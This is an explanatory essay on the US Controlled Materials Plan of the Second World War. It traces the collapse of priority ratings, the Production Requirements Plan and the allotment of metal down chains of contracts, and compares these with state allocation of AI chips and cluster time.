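# The Controlled Materials Plan of the Second World War and the state allocation of AI chips

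## What was the Controlled Materials Plan, and why compare it with AI chips?

The Controlled Materials Plan was the system the United States government used to ration steel, copper and aluminum among its war programmes from 1943 until the end of the Second World War. A committee of the War Production Board (WPB), the civilian agency that directed American war production, estimated each quarter's supply of each metal and divided it among a dozen claimants, such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. The claimants divided their shares among their contractors, which passed part of what they received to subcontractors. A firm needed an allotment, for a stated quantity and period, to buy the metals in the forms and shapes that the WPB listed. The government thus limited how much each programme could use. Private companies continued to manage the mills and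 most of the factories that turned the metal into tanks and ships, and to earn profits from them.

The US government steered the war economy by controlling materials, though it could have used contracts, finance, electric power, transport or manpower. *Full Tide of War*, part of the history of the war administration that the Bureau of the Budget published in 1946, compares a few key metals to a rudder for all of American industry. The planners were too hopeful in expecting almost everything else to fall into place. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed for a quarter and still lack valves or motors, so from February 1943 the WPB had to schedule the output of such components separately.

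American munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, soon after the plan took full effect, and standard accounts give the plan much of the credit. In *The Paradox of Planning*, the economists Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) argue instead that the plan was too small a change, and came too late, to explain the success of the mobilization.

### A shortage that price could not settle

*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) reports that five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941, so the armed services could draw on idle workers and factories. By the autumn of 1942 that slack was gone. The War Production Board calculated that the services' programmes for 1942 totalled about $60 billion, while estimated industrial capacity was about $40 billion. Industry produced 10 percent more than estimated, but still far less than the programmes required. For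 1943 the gap was about $45 billion.

Excess orders of this size not only went unfilled but also disrupted production. Each manufacturer with a contract hired workers and ordered machines, steel and bearings, and his suppliers did the same. Every factory ended up waiting for something that another factory had taken. *Full Tide of War* estimates that scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, stopped for short periods during the summer and autumn of 1942 because material did not arrive.

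Copper shows how severe the shortage of a single metal could be. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942), which the WPB's chairman sent to the Senate that February, put the expected supply for the year at 1,752,000 short tons. Military and other essential orders would take 1,708,000 tons of that if they continued at the rate of November 1941. That would leave 44,000 tons for everybody else, less than 5 percent of the 1,002,000 tons the whole country had consumed in 1940. This calculation somewhat overstates the loss to civilians, because the essential orders included machine tools and some supplies for civilian health. But it also leaves out the much larger programme that followed the attack on Pearl Harbor.

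In an ordinary market the price of copper would have risen until some buyers gave up or found a substitute, but the government was preventing this. *Executive Order 8734* (Roosevelt, 1941) had set up a price office in April 1941 to avoid profiteering and "unwarranted price rises". Its successor, the Office of Price Administration, controlled prices while the WPB controlled materials. Higher prices would probably have done little to allocate metal among military orders anyway. Many war contractors were paid their costs plus a fixed fee, which Congress limited to 7 percent of the estimated cost, so they could pass the price of metal on to the Treasury and had little reason to economize when it rose.

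Officials therefore had to decide whose orders to fill first. They began by assigning priority grades, but these stopped being useful in 1942 as more and more orders received the highest grades.

### The agencies and the men

The WPB was the third attempt in a year to put one body in charge of war production. In January 1941, *Executive Order 8629* (Roosevelt, 1941) created the Office of Production Management, which could decide which deliveries took priority. The industrialist William Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman headed it jointly, and the Secretaries of War and the Navy were its other members. In August 1941 Roosevelt added the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, chaired by Vice President Henry Wallace, to settle how much of the country's output should go to its own forces, to its allies and to civilians. The two bodies overlapped awkwardly, with the price administrator,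 Leon Henderson, working under Knudsen in the Office while ranking as his equal on the Board.

Roosevelt replaced both with the WPB in January 1942. Its chairman was Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, who had been executive director of the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board. *Executive Order 9040* (Roosevelt, 1942) gave him the powers of the two older bodies and made his decisions final. Nelson left the buying of weapons to the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, so for the rest of the war one set of officials placed the contracts and another controlled the metal needed to fill them. Military leaders repeatedly pressed for control of both, but neither Roosevelt nor Congress agreed.

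Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, designed the plan. When he joined the WPB as a vice chairman in September 1942, several rival schemes were already under discussion. A WPB committee that had visited England recommended the British method of allocating steel. A group of automotive engineers wanted to issue warrants for materials to each prime contractor, and the services wanted a fixed percentage of every scarce metal to distribute as they chose. Eberstadt held closed meetings with the parties and British advisers flown over for the purpose, and produced a compromise in which civilian officials would set the totals and the services would distribute the metal within them. Nelson asked for Eberstadt's resignation in February 1943, some weeks before the plan came into force, after a struggle over authority between Eberstadt and the other new vice chairman, Charles Wilson of General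 Electric.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 1942 | Roosevelt establishes the War Production Board |
| 24 January 1942 | Roosevelt abolishes the Office of Production Management and transfers its powers to the WPB's chairman |
| 27 March 1942 | The Second War Powers Act becomes law |
| September 1942 | Eberstadt becomes a vice chairman of the WPB |
| 2 November 1942 | The WPB announces the Controlled Materials Plan |
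| February 1943 | Eberstadt leaves the WPB |
| 1 April 1943 | The plan takes effect in part |
| 1 July 1943 | The plan takes full effect |
| 4 October 1945 | President Truman signs the order that ends the WPB |
| 3 November 1945 | The WPB closes and the Civilian Production Administration takes over its functions |

*Full Tide of War* gives two dates for the start. One passage says the plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943, the date in the table, and another says it began in the first quarter of that year and ran for ten quarters, to the end of the war. April is the more likely start, because ten quarters ending with the one in which Japan surrendered would have begun then. Some controls outlasted the WPB. In his order of October 1945, published by the Truman Library as *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*, Truman told the new agency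 to help industry return to production free of wartime controls, and to continue allocating scarce materials for low-priced goods while it did so.

### The legal authority

The president's power over materials came from statute. An Act of 28 June 1940 let him give priority to Army and Navy deliveries. Congress amended that provision in May 1941 and rewrote it in the Second War Powers Act (U.S. Congress, 1942). Title III of the 1942 Act let the president place defence contracts, including their subcontracts and orders for allied governments, ahead of any other contract, and require firms to accept and perform them first. Whenever he was satisfied that defence needs would cause a shortage of any material or facilities, he could also allocate the supply "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary in the public interest and for national defence.

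Officials could inspect a firm's books and summon witnesses. A person who wilfully disobeyed an order risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Congress also protected those who obeyed. A mill that failed to supply a private customer because it followed a government order owed no damages, even if a court later found the order invalid.

The president could exercise all these powers through any agency he chose. Congress used very similar language in the Defense Production Act of 1950, the source of today's priority and allocation powers.

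### Five degrees of state power

People who debate whether the state should "take over" an industry often conflate powers that the wartime government used separately. Five of these powers are worth distinguishing, from the mildest to the strongest.

The mildest method is buying, where the government acts as a customer and a firm may turn the order down. Knudsen told a House committee in April 1941 that his organization had placed over $12 billion of work through the Army and Navy in ten months (testimony printed in the Office for Emergency Management's *Defense*, 1941). Spending on that scale reshapes an industry, but it gives the buyer no right to be served before others.

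Setting priorities gives some customers the right to be served first. Early in 1941 the International Nickel Company was already favouring defence orders voluntarily, and the Office of Production Management then formally required the practice. A priority rating is a grade on an order that determines which customers the supplier serves first. It doesn't limit how much those customers can order, so it works only while their combined orders stay well below the supply.

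Under allocation, the government fixes the quantities, as it did in the Controlled Materials Plan. *Full Tide of War* describes the change from priorities to allocation as a move from a queue to a rationing system. The mill still owns its steel until it sells it, and the buyer still pays, but the mill has much less freedom to choose its customers, who can no longer buy as much as they can afford.

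When the government requisitions or seizes property, it takes the property itself, with or without the owner's consent, and pays compensation. Title II of the Second War Powers Act let the Secretary of War file a condemnation petition in court and immediately take over a building and the equipment in it, permanently or temporarily. A separate Act of October 1941 let the president requisition property needed for defence, and in 1942 Congress tied the payment to the Fifth Amendment's just-compensation rule.

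Ownership gives the state the most control, because it holds title to the plant and decides who runs it and what it makes. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* describes the wartime example, a federal programme of investment in factories and equipment. Few private firms outside aviation made weapons before the war, and the government paid for much of the missing capacity itself. It kept title to many of the new plants and had private companies operate them. This was state ownership without nationalization, if nationalization means taking over a firm or assets that belonged to somebody else.

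A government that owns more still needs the other powers. One that owned every shipyard and tank plant in 1943 would still have had to decide how much steel went to ships and how much to tanks. Those in charge also thought they needed private owners. Gropman quotes Henry Stimson, Roosevelt's Secretary of War, as saying that in a capitalist country "you've got to let business make money out of the process". By the height of the war, after-tax corporate profits had more than doubled in constant dollars.

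### The present question

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A cluster is a set of these chips with fast links between them, so they can work on one job together. Cluster time is the use of a cluster for a period, usually measured in chip-hours, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours. Private companies design most of the chips, own most of the large clusters and train the leading models. Some people have proposed that governments nationalize the companies that develop the most powerful AI. The wartime plan suggests an alternative, in which the firms stay in private hands but the state decides who gets chips and cluster time, how much and for what purpose. The comparison is attractive because every developer of large models needs the same scarce input, much as every weapons programme needed metal, so a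 state that controlled the input could steer the industry. It also calls for caution, because the aims differ. Eberstadt and his colleagues wanted the greatest possible output of weapons whose value nobody in the government disputed, whereas many of those who want AI companies in public hands worry about what the companies are making, and some would like the state to be able to slow it down.

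## Why did priority ratings break down in 1942?

The government turned to rationing metal after its priority ratings failed. Officials began issuing the ratings in the summer of 1940, and by 1941 many orders already had top ratings. But only about 15 percent of American industrial production was going to military uses when the United States entered the war, so an arsenal with a good rating could still usually get materials ahead of civilian customers. By the middle of 1942, military orders were mostly competing with each other.

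### How an order got its grade

The first ratings went to special military orders. The Army-Navy Munitions Board, a joint office for the two services' purchasing, issued a list of critical items. In March 1941 the Office of Production Management extended the system. The grades ran from A to C, each with ten numbered bands. Suppliers filled A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and all A orders before any B orders.

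When Nelson took over the WPB, he let the Munitions Board rate all purchases by the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the Coast Guard because he did not want to disturb a system already running. Most other manufacturers applied to the WPB for ratings. A firm that needed valves, wire or wheelbarrows stated on a form what they were for, and officials checked its product against an approved list and gave it a high rating, a low one or none. According to *Defensive War*, an earlier part of the Bureau of the Budget's history, the WPB received as many as 130,000 of these applications in a week during June 1942.

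Ratings also spread without official review, because a contractor with a rated order could "extend" the rating to his suppliers. A January 1943 article printed by the U.S. Naval Institute, a naval officers' association, describes a firm that has a rated order for a ship's generator and needs a steel forging. The firm puts its rating on the order to the forge, and the forge puts the same rating on its order for steel. The contractor judged for himself which materials the job required. In one case the Munitions Board found that a contract for raw material was the sixty-fourth subcontract in its chain.

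### Priorities inflation

Landon-Lane and Rockoff trace the breakdown to the officials who assigned ratings. If an official rated a contract A-1 and it ran late, nobody could blame him. Prime contractors had a similar reason to mark every subcontract A-1, although in theory a subcontract's rating reflected that of the main contract.

Customers with lower ratings then had to seek higher ones too. A low rating had at first meant a delay, but as war work took over more of industry it came to mean no delivery at all. The Naval Institute article contrasts a generator for a warship with one for a summer resort, which never arrived. The resort's loss did little harm, but a railroad with a low rating could also be left without supplies, and the war effort would have collapsed without the railroads. They and other essential industries had good reason to press for higher ratings, and did so.

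In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. When these filled up too, they added AA grades above them, and later AAA. The Manhattan District, which built the atomic bomb, also had to keep pace with this "gradual inflation of priorities", and *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's own history, covers the steps it took.

Some claimants insisted that certain orders had to be filled regardless of other needs, and officials began to assign material directly to those orders. At first they did this for programmes that needed only small quantities, but eventually they did it for so many that little metal remained for customers who relied on a rating.

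New grades could not fix the problem. For example, if a steel mill could ship 100 tons a month but held orders for 150 tons, all in the top grade, the rating would no longer help its manager choose among them, so he would go by the date of the order.

| Customer | Date of order | Tons ordered | Tons shipped under ratings | Tons shipped under allotments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyard | 1st of the month | 60 | 60 | 30 |
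| Tank maker | 8th | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Valve maker for escort vessels | 15th | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | | 150 | 100 | 100 |

Under priority ratings, the shipyard gets all its steel, even if it cannot use it until next year, and the valve maker gets none, even if otherwise finished escort vessels are waiting for its valves. If 150 tons of top-grade orders arrive every month and only 100 tons can be filled, the backlog grows by 50 tons a month. After six months, a new order waits three months for its turn. Customers respond by ordering earlier and asking for more than they need, which makes the queue even longer.

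Officials could create an even higher grade for the valve maker, and the mill would ship his 40 tons first. This works only while the new grade holds less than 100 tons of orders. The shipyard and the tank maker will apply for it too, and once they have it, the mill will go back to choosing among the orders by date.

If officials instead divide the month's steel before anyone orders it, as in the last column, each customer may order only up to his allotment. The mill's orders then come to 100 tons, and it can ship them all within the month. Ratings could still determine which orders the mill rolls first, but the last customer would get his steel too. This method is harder for officials, though, because they need a fairly accurate estimate of the supply and have to tell the shipyard that it will get half of what it wanted.

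*Full Tide of War* reports that some real shipyards, like the one in the example, held steel they could not install for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

From early 1942 the WPB's Requirements Committee allocated each quarter's materials among the claimants. But the people who issued ratings did not keep within the committee's figures, and ratings had no expiry date, whereas an allocation covered three months. *Defensive War* concludes that, with more top-rated orders than metal, a rating became only a "hunting license".

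### More orders than industry could fill

Allotments would have shared out the shortage sensibly, but they could not have closed the gap between the services' programmes and the country's capacity.

In peacetime, Congress limited military orders by limiting the money. In 1942 it appropriated almost $100 billion within six months and another $60 billion in the next four, mostly in lump sums. Procurement officers placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of the year, more than the whole economy had produced in any earlier year. The rating system encouraged this, because manufacturers who were offered high ratings felt sure of getting materials and signed further contracts even when their plants were full. As a result, production programs competed for materials, with merchant shipbuilding taking steel from the Navy and the Navy taking aluminium from aircraft production.

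Nelson had set up a small Planning Committee in February 1942, with no operating duties, to look for problems of this kind. The economist Robert Nathan chaired it, and another economist, Simon Kuznets, ran its research section. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) show that the committee started from national income, which its analysts expected to reach $105 to $110 billion in 1942. From this they judged that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year and $60 billion in 1943, on top of paying and feeding the troops. Planned munitions output for 1942 had been within that estimate in December, at $35 billion, but by 20 February it had risen to $47 billion.

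On 13 March Nathan checked the goals in another way. The goals for war production and expenditure in 1942 had reached $75 billion, or an average of $6.25 billion a month. Spending had begun the year at $2.5 billion a month, so it would have to climb to about $10 billion by December to meet them. He thought this wholly infeasible.

Four days later Nathan and Stacy May, the WPB's chief statistician, sent Nelson a memorandum. They put the stated goals for munitions and construction at $62.6 billion for 1942 and $110 billion for 1943, and proposed reducing them to feasible levels of roughly $40 billion and $60 billion. Their sample cuts spared aircraft and merchant ships, reduced Army ordnance from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion, and halved general construction. They called the individual cuts arbitrary and offered them as a starting point. They warned that if the goals stayed the same, the country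 would build new plants that had no materials, accumulate half-made goods that nobody could finish, and leave existing factories idle.

The two men admitted that their estimates were rough. For example, they had used the 1942 construction figure for 1943, and some weapons were costing less than the unit prices they had assumed. Even so, the 1942 estimate proved only slightly too low, a good result for a new method.

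The committee partly accepted a better objection, that high goals make people work harder. On 27 March it told Nelson that industry could not build the 60,000 aircraft that Roosevelt had asked for in 1942, yet advised him to keep the target "at least for psychological reasons". By the autumn the WPB had concluded that impossible goals did damage. Nathan's committee found that factories were running well ahead of schedule on items that were easy to make and well behind on the hard ones. The services needed both to make a usable weapon, so the metal in the surplus easy items did nothing for the war that year.

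The WPB's planners also disagreed about the cause of the shortages. At the meeting of 16 March Nathan blamed the government for allowing too much civilian production. May thought the priorities system, though imperfect, could still work if military production really got first claim on materials. The WPB cut civilian production hard. Over the war it issued about 400 orders banning the use of scarce materials in particular products and about 350 limiting what firms could make, most of them in 1942. In April Nelson expected civilian industry to finish converting to war production by the end of May. Yet production lines kept stopping through the summer, which suggests military orders alone were by then more than the system could handle.

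The services cut their programmes slowly and under protest. Nelson took the problem to Roosevelt and insisted that the services revise their plans themselves. The Army supply programme for 1942, which *Full Tide of War* puts at $62 billion on 1 February, fell to $45 billion on 6 April and $38 billion on 29 May. It rose to $40 billion in September, then dropped to $31 billion on 12 November, close to what industry produced for the Army that year. The February figure for the Army alone is higher than the WPB's January total for all the services, so the two probably did not count the same things, but the later cuts are clear.

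New factories were harder to stop. In April the WPB banned further expansion without its approval, but it automatically approved projects the services requested. The Planning Committee had to repeat its warning in May and again in June.

On 6 October Nathan told the War Production Board (WPB) that the programmes for 1943 added up to $115 billion, which he considered impossible. At later meetings, generals and admirals defended their programmes and asked the WPB to eliminate various civilian products instead. They nevertheless began to revise their plans, and Nelson, with Roosevelt's support, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the combined programme. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, credits Kuznets and Nathan with an immediate effect on war spending in 1942 and 1943. The Army made its first large cut within three weeks of their memorandum,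 but that summer's shortages also put pressure on the services, so the pair's calculations were probably not the only reason the services revised their plans.

### The Production Requirements Plan

Even with smaller programmes, officials had to decide how much metal each plant should get, and they lacked the information to do it. The Naval Institute article compares four possible sources. The services could estimate their own needs, but the Navy knew only the delivery dates in its main contracts. It did not know when the boatbuilder Higgins needed starting motors from Westinghouse, or when Westinghouse needed the copper to make them. The mills could report their orders, but they seldom knew what the metal was for. Aluminium for a destroyer might go into its fire-control equipment or a decorative fixture. The other two sources were the individual plants and the prime contractors, who could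 collect figures from their subcontractors.

The Production Requirements Plan (PRP) relied on reports from the plants. It grew out of an arrangement for makers of ball bearings, valves and bolts, who had to buy steel before they knew which customers would want the finished parts. Each firm reported how much steel it had used and how its sales were divided among the ratings. If the report looked reasonable, officials authorized the firm in advance to put certain ratings on orders for a stated quantity. The Office of Production Management opened the plan to firms on a voluntary basis in December 1941, and the WPB made it compulsory after the ratings collapsed.

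Each manufacturer under the plan filed a schedule that listed:

- its products and their ratings
- the critical materials it used and held in stock
- its outstanding orders
- its expected needs, month by month

Officials in Washington added up the schedules and compared the totals with the expected supply. The Requirements Committee divided each material broadly among the war programmes, and the staff then cut the individual schedules to fit. A plant received permission to buy set amounts of steel and copper over the next three months.

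Because officials looked at whole plants, when they had to cut a factory's copper they could withhold the steel it could no longer use. They could take account of the materials it already had in stock, and the reports revealed large excess inventories. The plan also took the power to rate orders for raw materials away from the prime contractors, who had done much to inflate the ratings.

The official history gives two accounts of when the Production Requirements Plan became compulsory. According to *Defensive War*, an order of 2 June 1942 covered some 30,000 plants in the metals industries from the third quarter of the year. According to *Full Tide of War*, the requirement applied to about 10,000 larger war contractors from October. The larger figure may count plants rather than firms, since the Naval Institute article describes some 30,000 reports a quarter, covering about 95 percent of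 war industry's basic material needs. If October is the right date, the WPB announced the plan's replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, only a month later.

The Army and some large industrialists attacked the plan as unworkable, arguing that Washington could not run such a complicated system and that most manufacturers did not know how much of their metal went into each priority product. They also argued that dividing the steel according to orders already on the books would make it harder to change the military programme, and that a producer whose schedule was lost would have to close, even if he made a vital part for a bombsight. The Army may also have opposed the plan because it would have replaced the rating system that the Munitions Board had built up.

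The article in the Naval Institute's journal takes a naval point of view but is fairer to the plan, and it supports the second complaint. A plant might make ordnance parts without knowing it, so officials could deny it metal because most of its output looked inessential. The WPB tried to solve this by putting a code on each order to identify the agency and the programme, but the code was slow to pass down the chain of suppliers. The article says that perhaps the most serious limitation was the time needed to understand and process the reports.

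Supporters of the plan conceded that the first few quarters would go badly. They expected firms to learn, and to be glad to escape the rating system's paperwork. New contracts would come with their own materials, and the WPB would hold back a reserve for emergencies and mistakes.

The plan never had those few quarters to itself. In the week of the November announcement, Time magazine wrote that it had strangled "in its own red tape". Novick, Anshen and Truppner, whose 1949 account Landon-Lane and Rockoff follow on this point, blame a staff that was too small and had too little time to organize, and opposition from some officials inside the WPB. The dates support their point about time. Still, a larger staff could not have told a bolt maker where his bolts would end up, and the plan's critics were right that this mattered.

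A prime contractor knew what he was building, so if each one collected his subcontractors' needs, officials could match metal to particular programmes and issue warrants that totalled the supply. The Naval Institute article notes that this method made no provision for the materials factories used in repairs and paid little attention to existing inventories. Eberstadt nevertheless made the chain of contracts the main channel for distributing metal under the Controlled Materials Plan.

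## How did the plan get steel from the mill to the factory?

The Production Requirements Plan worked badly partly because a bolt maker could not tell officials where his bolts would end up. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, officials instead asked the firm building the ship or tank. Permission to buy metal then passed down the same chain of contracts as the orders for parts.

### Where the design came from

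Eberstadt's compromise drew on Britain's steel allocation system, the automotive engineers' warrants and the services' request for a fixed percentage of each metal. The services got metal in bulk to divide among their own contractors, but the WPB set a new tonnage for every period, so a service's share could fall. Eberstadt kept the engineers' idea of a permit that follows the contract but applied it only to metal, though they had wanted it to cover components as well as materials. Valves, motors and bearings still moved under priority ratings, and their makers soon became the new bottleneck.

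Eberstadt had come to the WPB from the Army-Navy Munitions Board, and the Army backed him. *Full Tide of War* treats the switch to his plan as one of several ways military leaders sought control of the economy after Roosevelt had refused it to them outright. They did gain a good deal of control, because their officers would now decide which contractors got steel, though not how much each service could distribute.

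The WPB published an outline on 2 November and then took five months to put even part of it into operation. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked for the reason in Eberstadt's papers at Princeton and found that his files on the plan deal almost entirely with staffing. Few people who knew how to control materials were willing to move to Washington full time. The WPB also had to teach the procedure to its own officials, Army and Navy officers, and businessmen, and it ran schools for them in Washington and around the country. Some plants stayed under the Production Requirements Plan during the second quarter of 1943, while the new plan was starting.

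### Counting the steel in a ship

The procedure began with a bill of materials, a statement of how much of each material a factory needed to make one finished item. The War Production Board's *General Instructions on Bills of Materials* (14 November 1942) set out the rules for preparing it. The prime contractor had to compile the bill for the whole item, including most of the parts he bought from other firms, so he had to get figures from his subcontractors. He also had to send them the instructions so that everyone counted the same way.

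The main figure was the gross weight, the weight of the metal as the mill shipped it, including a reasonable allowance for offcuts, rejected parts and spoilage. Contractors usually also had to report the net weight, the metal left in the finished item, but they could send that later. The WPB illustrated the arithmetic with a piston ring. A six-cylinder motor with two rings on each piston has 12 rings, so the contractor multiplied the steel for one ring by 12, did the same for every other part, and added up the results for each material. Agencies always wanted the totals, but they asked for the part-by-part list mainly when a factory was making the same item repeatedly.

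The bills covered more materials than the plan rationed. A contractor who needed 100 pounds of castings in nickel silver, an alloy with 22 percent nickel and 26 percent zinc, had to report 22 pounds of nickel and 26 pounds of zinc. The WPB did not allot either metal under the plan, but it wanted to know how much of each the war programmes would use.

When asked, contractors also gave a lead time in months for each material, measured from the mill's delivery of the metal to the government's acceptance of the finished item. For a steel bar that would be forged, this included forging, heat treatment, machining, assembly and testing. The WPB told contractors to assume that metal would arrive when they needed it, which kept them from adding a few months for expected delays. Lead times let an agency work out which period's steel a ship due the following spring would need. They also made it harder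 to hide an order for plate that nobody could use for 18 months.

After sending in his bill of materials, the contractor had to revise it whenever a design change substantially altered the amount of any material he needed in a month. The WPB advised firms to assign a permanent group to the job, including people who understood both the engineering specifications and the production methods. Washington got the information it had lacked in 1942, but private firms did much of the clerical work.

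Each agency combined the bills with its production schedules and sent the totals to the WPB as its requirements.

### Dividing the supply

The WPB estimated how much of each metal would be available. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compared the estimates with what the mills later produced and found them quite close. The agencies always asked for more than the estimate, so the Requirements Committee had to decide who would go short. The committee had a member from each claimant agency and one from the State Department. Under the WPB's rules, however, its chairman made the committee's decisions. The chairman was the WPB's vice chairman in charge of programmes, a post Eberstadt held until he left.

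Accounts of the plan disagree about the number of claimant agencies because the number changed. The instructions of November 1942 named seven:

- the War Department
- the Navy Department
- the Maritime Commission
- the Aircraft Scheduling Unit, which acted for the Army Air Forces and the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics
- the Office of Lend-Lease Administration, which supplied the allies
- the Board of Economic Warfare
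- the Office of Civilian Supply

By August 1943 there were fourteen claimants, according to an article the U.S. Naval Institute published that month. The new ones mostly represented civilian services that the war depended on. They were the Department of Agriculture, the Office of Defense Transportation, the Office of Rubber Director, the Petroleum Administration for War, the National Housing Agency, the Office of War Utilities Director and the WPB's own Facilities Bureau. The railroads had to beg for a better rating in 1942, but now the Office of Defense Transportation claimed steel for transport.

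*Full Tide of War* (1946) puts the number of claimants at twelve but gives no date. It lists the Foreign Economic Administration, which took over the lend-lease office and the government's economic warfare work in September 1943, so twelve is probably a later figure. That merger accounts for only one of the two missing claimants, however.

The allotment period also changed between the outline and the working plan. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, the outline of November 1942 provided for monthly allotments, but the instructions issued two weeks later mentioned only "a specified period". When the plan took effect, the WPB allotted by the quarter, the Naval Institute article reports, and its first directions to steel and aluminium producers concerned the second quarter of 1943. Months still mattered for deliveries within the quarter. In April 1943, for example, the WPB sent brass mills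 and makers of copper wire special directions for April, May and June.

An agency that received less than it asked for had to cut its programmes to fit. The WPB kept accounts so that no agency could overdraw.

### Down the chain of contracts

The agency then divided its allotment among its prime contractors. Each contractor received a tonnage and an authorized schedule of how much to produce in the period. The two had to match, and the WPB promised every manufacturer with an authorized schedule an allotment for the materials that he and his subcontractors had to buy.

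The prime contractor kept the metal his own plant needed and allotted the rest to his subcontractors, and he had to approve a schedule for each of them. They could allot part of their metal to firms further down. So private companies rationed metal to other private companies on the government's behalf. The WPB's definition of an allotment covered every grant, from the Requirements Committee's grant to the Navy down to a boatyard's grant to the shop that made its brackets.

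Each grant came with an allotment number that identified the programme and the month. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare it to a ration ticket. A subcontractor put the number on his order to the mill, and the mill honoured it. The mill did not have to know what the steel was for, and no longer had to choose among dozens of customers who all held the highest rating.

The War Production Board's *Priorities* (1943) summarizes the plan's detailed rules, issued as numbered regulations, as they stood that June. Regulation 1 set out the rights and duties of everybody outside the WPB and the claimant agencies. Officials kept amending it as awkward cases came up. A direction of 22 May 1943, for example, let a brass mill accept an order for a product it did not make, provided it had arranged in advance for another producer to make the product and passed on the customer's allotment number. Regulation 4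 covered warehouse sales, and Regulation 3 covered priority ratings, which the WPB kept alongside the allotments.

The WPB could also issue production directives that told mills how much of each form or shape to make or ship in a given period. Allotments alone were not enough, because an allotment for plate was no use to a shipyard if the mills had spent the month rolling rails.

One weakness of the plan was that a bill of materials listed what a product needed but not what the factory already had, so a firm with six months' supply of steel could still qualify for more. The Production Requirements Plan had handled existing stocks better. The Naval Institute article warned that allocation by bill of materials tended to make large inventories permanent unless somebody controlled them separately. The WPB limited stocks of controlled materials through Regulation 2, with some exceptions. West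 Coast can makers, for instance, were exempt from mid-April to the end of September 1943.

Finally, the mill reported to the WPB what it had shipped, so officials could compare shipments with the allotments they had issued. Cheating was a crime and carried the penalties that the Second War Powers Act set for breaking any allocation order.

### An example with fifty landing craft

The numbers in this example are invented. The Navy wants 50 landing craft in March 1944. The shipyard's bill of materials shows 120 tons of steel for each one, including waste. The yard uses 110 tons in the hull, and another firm uses the other 10 tons to build the bow ramp to the yard's drawings. The lead time is four months for the hull steel and five for the ramp steel, so the mills must deliver the ramp steel in October 1943 and the hull steel in November.

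The Navy therefore includes 50 × 120 = 6,000 tons in its claim for the fourth quarter. If the Requirements Committee grants the claim in full, the Navy allots 6,000 tons to the shipyard, along with a schedule for 50 craft. The yard allots 50 × 10 = 500 tons to the ramp maker and keeps 5,500. Each firm orders its own steel and puts the allotment number on the order. The mills ship 6,000 tons and report it, and the WPB charges the steel to the Navy.

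If the committee cuts the Navy's allotment by 15 percent and the Navy cuts every programme by the same proportion, the shipyard gets 5,100 tons, enough for 42 and a half craft. It should reduce the schedule to 42 and give the ramp maker 420 tons. The hulls then take 4,620 tons, which leaves 60 to spare.

The yard could also handle the cut badly. If it had already promised the ramp maker 500 tons and preferred not to change that, it would have 4,600 tons left for hulls, enough for 41. The ramp maker would still deliver 50 ramps, nine more than the yard could use.

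| | Full allotment | Cut of 15%, schedule reduced to 42 | Cut of 15%, ramp maker spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel allotted to the shipyard (tons) | 6,000 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Passed to the ramp maker | 500 | 420 | 500 |
| Kept by the shipyard | 5,500 | 4,680 | 4,600 |
| Left over at the shipyard | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Craft finished | 50 | 42 | 41 |
| Ramps without a craft | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The loss is small here because the chain has only two firms. A real warship had hundreds of suppliers, and each had to hear about a cut in time to change its orders.

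The Navy could choose where to make the cut. Suppose its allotment was 40,000 tons, with 6,000 for landing craft and 34,000 for larger ships. A 15 percent cut would take away 6,000 tons. If an invasion was coming, the Navy could take all of it from the larger ships and still build every landing craft. Under Eberstadt's arrangement, an official at the WPB had only to set the total. If he had been cutting plants one by one, he could hardly have chosen to spare the landing craft, because he would have had to know the Navy's plans.

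### Class A and Class B products

The chain of contracts suited products like the ramp, which one firm makes for one customer, much better than it suited ball bearings. A bearing maker might have thousands of customers, each ordering bearings made from a few pounds of steel, and would have had to collect a small allotment from every one of them before he could order a ton.

The WPB therefore split manufactured products into two classes. Class B products were those on an official list, and Class A products were all others made from controlled materials. The WPB published the list on 2 November 1942 and again on 14 November, then issued a new version, the *Official CMP Class B Product List* (1942), on 21 December. That version contains the parts that nearly every war factory bought, such as bearings, electric motors, pumps and storage batteries, as well as bicycles, hospital beds, lawn mowers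 and glue pots.

Manufacturers of Class B products applied directly to the WPB on a form called CMP-4B. They had to file a separate application for each class of product and state the quantity in the unit that the list prescribed. They reported most machinery in dollars and most aircraft parts by number. Makers of coal pulverizers had to give the pounds of coal their machines could grind in an hour, based on a particular grade of Pittsburgh coal. The WPB division responsible for the industry then allotted the metal.

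The bearing maker already had his steel, so the shipyard was not allowed to claim it again. For this reason, prime contractors left the metal in Class B products out of their bills of materials. They did list some of these products by name, quantity and date needed, so officials knew how many each programme would need.

Internal combustion engines were on the list, so the 120 tons in the landing-craft example include no steel for the engine. The engine maker would normally apply directly to the WPB. When the shipyard's schedule fell from 50 craft to 42, the ramp maker's steel fell with it, but the engine maker's stayed the same unless someone at the WPB noticed that he needed less. The WPB allowed an exception for engines and tracked tractors, under which the industry division could let a claimant agency allot the metal for a particular programme.

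The rule against counting metal twice led to some odd results. The War Production Board's *Products and Priorities* (1945), a monthly handbook for manufacturers, explains the rule with the example of a wooden desk. A desk made with steel wire nails was a Class B product, because the nails were a controlled material. A desk whose only metal was screws was not, because screws were a Class B product and their manufacturer had already obtained the steel.

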